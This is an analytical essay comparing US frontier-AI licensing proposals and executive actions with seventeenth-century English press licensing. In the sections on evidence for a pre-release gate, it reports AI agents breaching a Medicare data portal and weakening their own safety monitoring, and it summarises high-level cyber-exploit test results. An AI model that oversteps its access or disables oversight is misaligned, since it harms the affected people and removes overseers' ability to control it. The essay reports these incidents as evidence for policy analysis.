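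Private assessors would not remove the need for officials either. The July bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. This official would write the rules, license and oversee the verification organisations, and receive registrations and incident reports. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days, including the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the terms for licensing verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing too little to set up the office responsible for this work.

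None of these designs has developers' competitors do the testing. The Stationers' Company searched rivals' premises and had a commercial interest in what it found, so an examiner that doesn't sell models would already improve on the English arrangement.

### The standard for a decision

Salvador's Certification Basis is the most precise of the proposed standards because a model passes or fails each item. The regulator writes a new one for each model, in talks with the company that has to meet it.

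Under the SAFE AI draft, models must meet safety standards that the government sets, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The phrase "unacceptably dangerous" alone gives an official about as much discretion as "offensive" did in the 1662 Act, a word the Commons complained that nobody had defined. The statute could narrow that discretion by tying the judgement to test results, for instance by requiring the official to identify a failed test.

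The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, the developer writes its own framework and the verifier judges whether it is adequate. This avoids fixing technical rules in statute while the technology is still changing, which is one of the Foundation's reasons for supporting the bill. However, two verifiers could judge similar frameworks differently, at least until the Under Secretary's minimum requirements narrowed the difference.

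### What the government could refuse

A press licenser could only refuse to let a text be printed, whereas a model regulator could intervene at several points. The proposals differ in how many of these points they cover.

| | Condition for going ahead | Who tests | How the government stops a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador's scheme | Authorisation before training, and certification before deployment | The company, with the regulator verifying | It withholds either permission |
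| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | It withholds approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Federal safety standards, with tests before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary blocks the release or issues an emergency order |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | The government uses a power to block dangerous models |

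Only Salvador's scheme requires permission to train, but the SAFE AI draft would also let CAISI constrain development. CAISI could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain a specified degree of human involvement in the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The press laws contained nothing quite like it. Star Chamber and Parliament limited the number of presses and apprentices, but not how fast a printer could improve his craft.

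Internal use is a separate stage because a company can use a model itself long before it sells access. The SAFE AI draft requires tests before internal use. The July FRONTIER bill had no such requirement, but it let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company.

On public release, the proposals differ mainly in what happens if the government does nothing. Under MONITOR, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer cannot release a model until the regulator approves it. Under FRONTIER, a developer could release a model unless an official intervened. Only MONITOR is a licence in the strict sense, because it makes permission the normal condition of release, while FRONTIER's licences are for the verifiers. The SAFE AI draft falls somewhere between the two because it combines compulsory standards and testing with a power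 to block release.

That choice matters more when a developer releases a model's weights. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can obey an emergency order by switching it off. Once the weights are public, an order achieves very little because nobody can recall them. A power to intervene after release may therefore be enough for a hosted service, but a government that wants any say over open weights has to decide before they are released.

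### Deadlines and appeals

Drug regulation shows how much a deadline can matter. Salvador recounts that the American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. If the agency did nothing by then, the company could start selling it. Congress lengthened the period to 180 days in 1962, and a review team now has six to ten months. The deadline protected companies from a slow regulator, but it also meant that an overworked one approved drugs by default.

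Someone drafting a licence for AI has to decide how long a review can last and what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Automatic approval would force the regulator to hire enough staff or let models through unexamined. Automatic refusal would let it block a product by ignoring it, as any licenser could under the 1662 Act, which set him no time limit. Starting the review early eases the problem. In Salvador's scheme, much of the work on requirements happens during the training run, and evaluators stationed inside a company, as in the SAFE AI draft, could begin before the developer had a finished product waiting for release.

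A company could normally appeal under general American law, which lets it ask a federal court to set aside an agency's final decision if the decision was arbitrary or exceeded the agency's powers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises "due process" under the SAFE AI draft. But lawsuits are slow and frontier models go out of date quickly, so a company could win its case after the model had lost most of its value. A fast internal appeal to someone other than the original examiner would probably be more useful to developers. That appeal would also have to handle evidence that neither side can safely publish, such as a test showing how well a model helps with a biological weapon.

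### Duties after release

A bookseller had few further duties to the censor after receiving an imprimatur, but a company would have continuing duties after its model was approved, because people find new uses and weaknesses once a model is available. Salvador's deployment card requires the company to maintain safety and security measures. The July FRONTIER bill adds a public registry and a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

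The July bill defines a "critical safety incident" fairly narrowly, as one of four kinds of event: theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a designed evaluation and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, so a company would not have to report deception that its researchers deliberately provoked in a test.

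The SAFE AI draft also includes incident reporting and civil penalties for breaking its rules. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Updates are difficult for any licensing scheme to handle, as reprints were under the press laws. Developers constantly alter models by training them further or connecting them to new tools. Re-examining every change would leave a regulator little time for other work, but without any re-examination, companies could get a less capable version approved and strengthen it later. The sensible rule is to re-examine changes that could add a dangerous capability, though the regulator would still need a way to identify them.

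### How the bills reached this point

The proposals in Congress became stricter and more favourable to the states over the second half of 2026. FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the part on frontier oversight went from draft to introduced bill in only seven weeks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws on AI.

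The July version of FRONTIER kept part of that policy and would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for frontier developers. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a duty of care for AI firms, a federal power to block unsafe models, and again an override of state laws. By December, none of the three leading proposals overrode stronger state rules, and Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

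A developer might therefore need further permission after federal approval, because a state could impose stricter conditions on the same model. The system was simpler for English printers, since one Act covered the whole kingdom.

### Licensing without a licensing law

While Congress was drafting legislation, the federal government had begun to influence which models companies released. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Before then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and concentrated on overriding state laws.

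On 2 June President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on "promoting advanced artificial intelligence innovation and security". It called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Conner (2026) examines the consequences in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*.

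Much of the rest of the order concerned cybersecurity. The law firm Akin Gump lists the tasks the order set in *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, again in "voluntary collaboration" with developers. The government's personnel office had until 1 August to widen its hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

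Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export-control powers that forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both came back on 1 July. The government and Anthropic disagreed over a reported flaw in the models. Without a published standard, outsiders had no agreed way to judge whether the flaw was serious enough to justify a withdrawal. Under a scheme like Salvador's, the two sides would at least have been arguing about whether the models had failed a specific listed requirement.

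OpenAI's turn came with GPT-5.6. At the government's request, the company limited the model's first release.

The administration had its voluntary framework by August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether participating companies could still share models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to disclose details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

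The framework is secret, unlike the licensing statute of 1662, which had many faults but which printers could read. A developer that has not seen the framework can't tell whether its next model falls under it, while firms that have seen it can plan around terms that a newcomer doesn't know. A company that wants another government's experts to test its model can't check whether that is allowed.

### Is it really a licence?

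Conner's title calls this a de facto licensing system. Hashim and colleagues, who want stronger federal law, take much the same view, writing that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A request for early access is formally voluntary, but after June every developer knew that the government could take a finished product off the market. Developers therefore have good reason to wait until officials are satisfied, whatever the order says about licensing.

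The two known cases resemble licensing to different degrees. Anthropic had already released its models when the letter arrived, so the government was recalling a product, and regulators can recall cars and food without licensing them. The GPT-5.6 case is closer to licensing, because OpenAI held back the general release after officials asked it to. But a company might agree to one such request out of prudence or goodwill. The evidence would be stronger if developers regularly waited for consent before releasing models, or if a model was never released because the government didn't consent. Such evidence is hard to collect because the framework is unpublished.

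Because the order disclaims licensing, it gives officials no basis for punishing a company that releases a model without asking permission. Any compulsion has to come from another law, which in June was export control law.

### The authority behind the June letter

The Commerce Department's powers over exports come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. The department's regulations also let officials notify a single company in writing that a particular export needs a licence, without first making a general rule. Passing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

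These powers over exports can also affect domestic users. Selling access to an American citizen in Ohio is not an export, but a company that serves millions of people online may not know each user's nationality or location. If it can't reliably identify the foreign users, a restriction on foreign access can push it to withdraw the model from everyone.

A company could challenge this authority by disputing what counts as an export. A customer abroad who uses a model on an American server receives its answers but not its weights. In past opinions on cloud computing, the department distinguished between sending software abroad and letting someone abroad use it remotely. A company could argue that Congress gave the department power over sending software abroad but not over remote use. The argument would be weaker if the department could show that the answers contained controlled technology. The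 government would have a different difficulty with open weights, because export rules generally exclude software and technology that is already public.

A company would find it harder to get a court to hear its case than under an ordinary licensing law. The 2018 Act exempts the department's export decisions from most of the federal rules on how agencies make policy and how courts review it. The company could still argue that officials had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it could not make the usual claim that a decision was arbitrary.

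The closest English parallel to the June letter may be Elizabeth I's proclamations against particular books, which were outside the licensing system. The letter also dealt with named products under a general power, and officials did not need a licensing scheme to send it.

The government has continued to set terms in this way. In early December, the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, while bills to require independent verification were still proposals. Legislation may not replace these arrangements soon. The SAFE AI draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models, and these would take effect almost at once, but most of its other provisions would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the standards and routine testing would not apply until mid-2028.

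## The safety case for a gate before release

All of these arrangements make developers wait for officials, or let officials stop them. Supporters justify this by pointing to harms that would be too large and too permanent to deal with afterwards. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some capabilities of a frontier model could cause severe harm.
2. A developer may not foresee these capabilities before they appear.
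3. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
4. Punishment after a disaster can't repair the damage, and it does little to deter people whom the authorities can't find or who could never pay.
5. Somebody therefore has to check a model before its release.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out most of this case by describing three problems. First, dangerous capabilities can emerge during training, or after release when users discover new ways to draw them out, and no developer can test for everything. Second, safeguards on a released model are imperfect because people keep finding ways round them. Third, models can spread beyond their developer's control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The problems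 make each other worse, since a developer who doesn't know about a model's dangerous capabilities can't guard against them, and may publish the weights before anyone finds out.

They did not think the models of 2023 had capabilities of this kind, and they proposed licences only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They warned that premature rules could lock in poor standards, hold back safety research and lead to capture by industry if the regulator lacked experts. Several contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that might well have needed a licence. The case for a gate today depends largely on whether the evidence since 2023 meets their condition for licensing.

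### Hacking ability

The strongest evidence concerns cyberattacks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's tests, in which models had to write exploits for flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had already fixed the flaws.

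In a second test, the team ran models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale, with the fifth step meaning full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten targets that all had the latest security fixes.

To look for unknown flaws, the team put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old bug that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs behind this discovery cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for exploits overnight and had a complete one by morning. This last result is only an anecdote, but it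 matters a great deal to the safety case. Skilled attackers could already write exploits, and a tool that lets unskilled people do the same would increase the number of capable attackers.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and outsiders could check few of the findings because more than 99 per cent of the flaws had no fix yet. But the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also saw a jump in hacking ability. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months in frontier models, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

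A regulator in early 2026 could have known that hacking ability was rising fast and had tests ready, but could not have known which model would cross a given line. *The AI Security Landscape*, an overview by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes frontier capabilities as still "on trend". But Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and only a month earlier the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This uncertainty is enough for the second step of the argument, because a test before release is useful whenever the developer can't predict its result.

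### Biological weapons and misbehaving agents

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, partly because the most informative experiment could be illegal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned, uses the term "uplift study" for a comparison of people with and without a model, such as the virus test in Salvador's scheme. Researchers usually replace weapons work with harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

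The evidence that AI models could help someone acquire a biological weapon is mixed. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. A recent study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks chosen to stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. During 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This was a reasonable precaution, but those tests are much weaker evidence of danger than tests showing that the models did help novices would be.

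Sceptics often reply that a novice would still lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people normally learn in a laboratory. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) challenges this with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can do more than experts might expect. But working with a virus requires different skills, so the case is weak evidence of how many people could do that.

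A frontier licence would also fail to cover some of the biological risk. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, only 3 per cent of which had any safeguards. Another study rated 23 per cent of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow tools like these out of their definition of frontier AI and suggested separate rules for them.

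AI systems can also do harm that no user intended. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An agent is a model that carries out tasks with little supervision. In June one of these agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

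These cases support the claim that developers can't fully predict how their models will behave, but none comes close to a catastrophe. An examiner would have caught the behaviour before release only if it had appeared in a test. The three-month delay in telling Australia is a better argument for compulsory incident reports than for a licence.

### What attackers have done so far

Tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, but evidence of what attackers actually do with AI has come more slowly. Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents when he launched the agency's annual report on 3 November 2026. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that AI was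 uncovering. Three weeks after the launch, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises that second report, whose details weaken the case for a gate. The attackers mostly combined hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, so blocking the next frontier model would not have stopped them. They also exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC said ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, which suggests governments might get more protection from helping hospitals and councils update their software than from examining models.

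Supporters of a gate have a fair answer to each point. The attackers' open models were once new releases, and no government can now withdraw them. Good practice protects only the organisations that follow it. The NCSC complained mainly that many still neglect the basics, and AI lets attackers find a forgotten password or an unguarded entry point in minutes.

The agency was also describing the tools attackers had in the autumn, and frontier models had since improved. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built for hacking tests, which contained no planted flaws. A simulation is easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that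 its test networks lack the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected organisation.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

The third step of the argument is close to a fact for open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it and share it. A determined user can also remove its safeguards by training it further. The developer can release a safer version but can't make people switch to it.

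Open-weight models also catch up quickly. AISI found in 2025 that they trailed the frontier by six to ten months in hacking tests, and the gap has since narrowed. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the strongest closed models before everyone has something similar. It isn't clear that open models will match the April 2026 jump as quickly.

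Officials have already tried something like a check before publication. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability before then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that the model performed well below the most recent frontier models. The episode suggests that a quick preliminary test is feasible. It doesn't show what the two governments could have done about a worse result, since the company was outside their jurisdiction.

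A licence could require developers of open-weight models to remove harmful material from the training data, which could give an examiner an option besides approving or refusing the weights. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this filtering made a model about ten times more resistant to later misuse than safeguards added after training did. However, it may also make models worse at legitimate science.

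The third step is much weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can switch it off. Someone could still steal the weights, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. The case for examining hosted models before release therefore rests mostly on the damage they could do before anyone noticed and on the limits of punishment.

Those limits depend on whom the law is trying to deter. A company worth $10 billion that risks causing $500 billion of damage can lose only its $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make it as careful as it should be. A foreign criminal with a downloaded model may have nothing to fear. But leading AI companies are rich and easy to find, so they are better targets for liability than most. The fourth step is therefore weakest for the companies that a frontier licence would cover, except where the possible damage far exceeds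 what they could pay.

The last step also needs more support than it usually gets, because a check before release need not involve the government. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April when no law required it to. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* observes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the model's capabilities, which limited the effect of Anthropic's restraint. One company's caution protects the public only until a competitor catches up, and the company loses customers in the meantime. The best reason for a licence instead of voluntary restraint is that a compulsory check would bind every company within the government's reach.

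### The safety argument of 1662

Charles II's government believed it was protecting the public too. In May 1662 his Secretary of State, Sir William Morice, delivered the message blaming the press for the civil war. As Deazley reports, the king also blamed the press for "the Schisms in the Church", and considered the press bill more important to the peace of the kingdom than any except the one for settling its armed forces. The House ordered its committee to sit every day until it had finished.

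Morice had good reason to mean it. By a common estimate, fighting and disease in the civil wars had killed nearly 200,000 people in England, and the wars had ended with the execution of the king's father. Printers had produced many hostile pamphlets after controls collapsed in 1641. His case fits the same five steps. The harm was enormous, and nobody could tell in advance which pamphlet would help to cause it. Officials could not recover every copy from its buyers, and hanging the printer afterwards would not undo the harm. So a licenser had to read each book before it was printed.

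Few people now accept Morice's conclusion. Religion, taxes and the powers of the Crown also drove the conflict, and a government that feared its critics was badly placed to judge how much they mattered. England did not return to civil war on that scale after licensing ended in 1695, despite Jacobite risings in 1715 and 1745, but so much else had changed by then that this is only weak evidence against him. Still, a sincere fear of catastrophe was not enough to make press licensing a good policy, and anyone who makes the same kind of argument for AI should be able to say what is different.

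Examiners can measure some of the danger of an AI model, whereas a licenser in 1662 had no test for whether a manuscript would cause a rebellion. If two examiners disagree about whether an exploit gives an attacker control of a machine, they can run it again. Other risks are harder to measure. Biological tests rely on harmless substitutes. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about which capabilities would matter for loss of control, in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's power to stop them. They also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are in a test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A model that hacks a system in a test is certainly capable of hacking, but if it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that it can't.

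A pamphlet could start a rebellion only by persuading readers, who could reject its argument or read a reply. Someone must still decide to launch an attack with malicious code, but the attack can harm people without persuading them of anything.

This difference depends on what the licence covers. Anderljung and colleagues list "highly persuasive, individually tailored" disinformation among their examples of dangerous capabilities. An examiner who blocked a model for being too persuasive would be deciding which arguments the public could safely hear, as Morice wanted licensers to do. A licence limited to hacking, weapons development and similar abilities would avoid most of that problem.

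Printed copies, like released models, were hard to recall, so reversibility separates the two cases less clearly than supporters of AI licensing tend to assume. The cases differ more in whether anyone can repair the harm. Opponents of a pamphlet could answer it the following week, and a government could survive a good deal of abuse in print, but nobody can repair the harm of an epidemic by publishing a reply.

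### Normal technology and marginal risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making models safe, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender plans to advertise a product or steal passwords. They think the main defences belong downstream, for instance in email filters.

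Narayanan and Kapoor group licensing with other attempts to stop powerful AI from spreading. They think such policies are hard to enforce and leave the technology in fewer hands, so one failure can do more damage. They would rather build resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

Anderljung and colleagues agree with much of this. They say that the harm in a model's output often depends on context, and they want protection outside the model, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order. But resilience isn't yet a proven substitute. Bengio and colleagues, whose contributors include Narayanan and Kapoor, found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks. Known funding for these measures is also small compared with the money going into AI itself.

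Attackers may adopt AI faster than their targets, which further weakens the argument from slow adoption. Bengio and colleagues note that operators of critical systems need reliable tools and have no standard way to check their quality, whereas a criminal can try again when a tool fails. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to favour attackers in the short term. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually, as they did with fuzzers, older programs that search for bugs by feeding software random input. If they are right, a delay of some months while defenders repair their systems could help a lot, and permanent refusal would rarely be necessary.

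A long or broad restriction could do harm, since the same models help people fix flaws. Horne said that the developers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. A regulator who kept a model from everyone would delay this work as well as attacks. Anthropic's limited release in April avoided some of that delay by giving defenders access first.

Another common objection is that a release may add little marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If anyone can download a model that is just as good at hacking, refusing a licence to a new one protects nobody. The objection has merit, and it suggests a useful rule for the regulator, which is to approve any model that adds little risk to what is already freely available. Under that rule, the test results would have favoured publishing Kimi K3's weights, at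 least for hacking.

This argument works less well against having a licence at all. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10 per cent, each might look acceptable, but the total risk would be about 2.6 times its starting level. The baseline also depends on policy. Two rival developers can each truthfully say that the other is about to release something similar. A rule that applied to both would remove that excuse, unless a third developer outside the rule published its own model anyway.

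### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows which of these disagreements matters most. A gate is worth having if

p × C × s > D + R + A

Here p is the chance per year that released models cause a catastrophe if there is no gate, C is the harm the catastrophe would do, and s is the share of that expected harm the gate would prevent. The gate would also do harm each year by delaying releases (D), wrongly refusing harmless models (R), and giving officials a power to refuse that they could abuse (A).

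All the figures below are invented. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the gate would prevent 30 per cent of the expected loss. Suppose also that the gate costs $3 billion a year, made up of $2 billion from delay and $0.5 billion each from wrongful refusals and abuse. Only the chance of a catastrophe changes from row to row.

| Chance of catastrophe per year | Expected loss without a gate | Loss the gate prevents | Cost of the gate | Net benefit |
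|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | −$2.7 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | 0 |
| 5% | $50 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |

The gate breaks even at a chance of 1 per cent a year. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent should reject the gate, and someone who thinks it is 5 per cent should want it even if it works only half as well as the table assumes. Informed people disagree far more about this probability than about the cost of a few weeks' delay, so the answer depends mainly on the probability. The marginal-risk objection also applies here, because the gate would prevent a much smaller share of the loss if attackers could do the same damage with models that are already public. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the exercise itself, because they think nobody can estimate the probability of such unprecedented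 events well enough to base policy on it.

The cost of abuse is probably the next most uncertain figure, and a government could easily set it too low. At a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the gate's costs would exceed its benefits only if abuse cost more than $12.5 billion a year. At 1 per cent, any increase in the estimated cost of abuse would make the gate not worth having.

Morice's bill would have easily passed this test on his own estimates. He thought another rebellion was likely, knew how much harm the last one had done, and had no reason to count suppressing the king's critics as a harm. The calculation gives no protection against an official who is sincerely wrong about the danger. Evidence that people outside the government could check would help, and the hacking tests come closer to providing it than anything Morice had.

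## How a power to refuse becomes censorship

The 1662 Act banned "offensive" books as well as heretical, seditious and schismatical ones, so the books it banned could change with the king even if its wording did not. In a passage that Robertson quotes, the Commons wrote in 1695 that "Books against Popery" would have counted as offensive if James II, the Catholic king driven out by the Revolution of 1688, had still been on the throne. Most MPs thought such books did the country good.

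John Locke had made a similar complaint a few months earlier. He thought the Act's terms were so general that no book could pass unless it suited the "humors" of the people running Church and state. He wondered whether they might one day find the motion of the Earth heretical. The Earth's motion is a matter of fact, so a loose standard could let an examiner suppress findings as well as opinions.

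### The licenser's incentives

A vague standard did more damage because a licenser risked more by allowing a bad book than by refusing a good one. On 11 January 1693 Edmund Bohun, the Tory licenser, approved *King William and Queen Mary conquerors*, an anonymous pamphlet by Charles Blount which argued that the new monarchs had a conqueror's right to the throne. Bohun liked the idea because it let Tories obey William and Mary without approving of the revolt against James. Many MPs hated it because a conquered people might have no rights against its king. By 21 January the House of Commons had Bohun in custody, and a week later he had lost his post. Blount attacked Bohun in print that same month, and Macaulay believed the pamphlet had been a trap, though Blount may have meant what he wrote.

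If Bohun had refused to license the pamphlet, he would have annoyed Blount but would not have been summoned by a committee. An earlier case also shows the risk of approving a book. Clegg's *Censorship and the law* notes that William Prynne's attack on the theatre, *Histrio-mastix*, had been authorised when Star Chamber tried him for it in 1634. The judges sentenced Prynne to lose his ears and fined Thomas Buckner, who had licensed the book, £50.

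The 1662 Act did not make licensers give reasons for a refusal, and it gave authors no appeal. A powerful friend could help an author more than a good argument. In 1672 the Company's wardens seized sheets of Andrew Marvell's *The Rehearsal Transpros'd*, a satire on an intolerant clergyman that had first appeared without a licence. The Earl of Anglesey then told Roger L'Estrange, the Surveyor of the Press, that Charles II, who also disliked the clergyman, did not want the book suppressed. L'Estrange made some cuts and licensed it.

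Officials were just as selective about whom they punished. The historian Michael Treadwell found that, while the 1662 Act was in force, the government seems never to have charged anyone over a book that was merely unlicensed. Robertson (2009), in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, agrees, and sees this as efficiency. A missing licence was easier to prove than sedition, so officials used that charge against books they disliked for other reasons. An AI regulator could do the same. Any complicated scheme produces small breaches, and a government that usually overlooks them could punish them when the company responsible has a chatbot that embarrassed officials.

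Writers also censored themselves before a licenser saw their work. L'Estrange himself said that people who write "in fear of a Law" hide their meaning in hints. William Denton said in 1689 that he had kept back a political treatise for several years because the government would not have tolerated it. The Crown censored even loyal authors. According to Robertson, Charles I blocked Robert Filmer's *Patriarcha* and Charles II blocked Thomas Hobbes's *Behemoth*, and neither book appeared in the official records for decades.

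An AI developer can self-censor more thoroughly than an author, by training a model to avoid a whole subject. Seventeenth-century readers knew to look for hints of what an author had left out, but a user who gets a bland answer today can't tell whether the model lacks the information or a nervous developer trained it to leave that information out.

Licensers could also shape opinion through what they approved. *Licensing, Censorship, and Religious Orthodoxy in Early Stuart England* (1998), which covers the decades before the civil war, argues that they influenced which religious works were published with an appearance of mainstream legitimacy. A safety certificate might give an AI model the same appearance if the examiners had looked at its politics.

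### How much the licensers suppressed

Historians disagree about how much these controls kept out of print. *The Theory and Practice of Censorship* (McElligott, 2023) describes the older view, that the collapse of press control in 1641 released a mass of writing that censors had held back. Fredrick Siebert, who held this view, compared English press control to that of Communist Russia in 1952, and the Marxist historian Christopher Hill, who shared it, thought the control amounted to "thought-control". The number of publications did jump, from 848 in 1640 to 3,666 in 1642, according to *Principle and Politics in Milton's Areopagitica* (Dobranski, 2012).

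The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie and the historian Sheila Lambert challenged this reading of the jump (Clegg 2009, *The end of censorship*). Caution is warranted because a count of titles gives an eight-page pamphlet the same weight as a large folio, and people in a country on the edge of civil war would have wanted news even if Star Chamber had not been abolished.

Cyndia Clegg's counts also suggest that officials intervened rarely, at least at first. She found 23 actions against books or their authors in Elizabeth's 45 years and 25 in James I's 22. Robertson puts the figure at 70 for Charles I between 1625 and 1640, more than four a year. In *Press Censorship in Caroline England*, Clegg argues that historians find Charles's censorship either draconian or benign because his government and its critics both appealed to order, tradition and law, for opposite ends.

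In the best-known low estimate, McKenzie reckoned that the London trade issued about 100,000 titles and editions between 1641 and 1700, and found official suspicion of only 400, or 0.4 per cent. Robertson searched more records and counted at least 2,500 suspect titles and editions against 90,607 that survive, or about 2.75 per cent. Part of the gap comes from how they counted editions. McKenzie included every edition in the trade's output, but Robertson doubts that he did so for the suspect works. *Eikon Basilike*, a book of meditations published as the work of the executed Charles I, went through 38 English editions in 1649 but appears only once in the Commons' journals.

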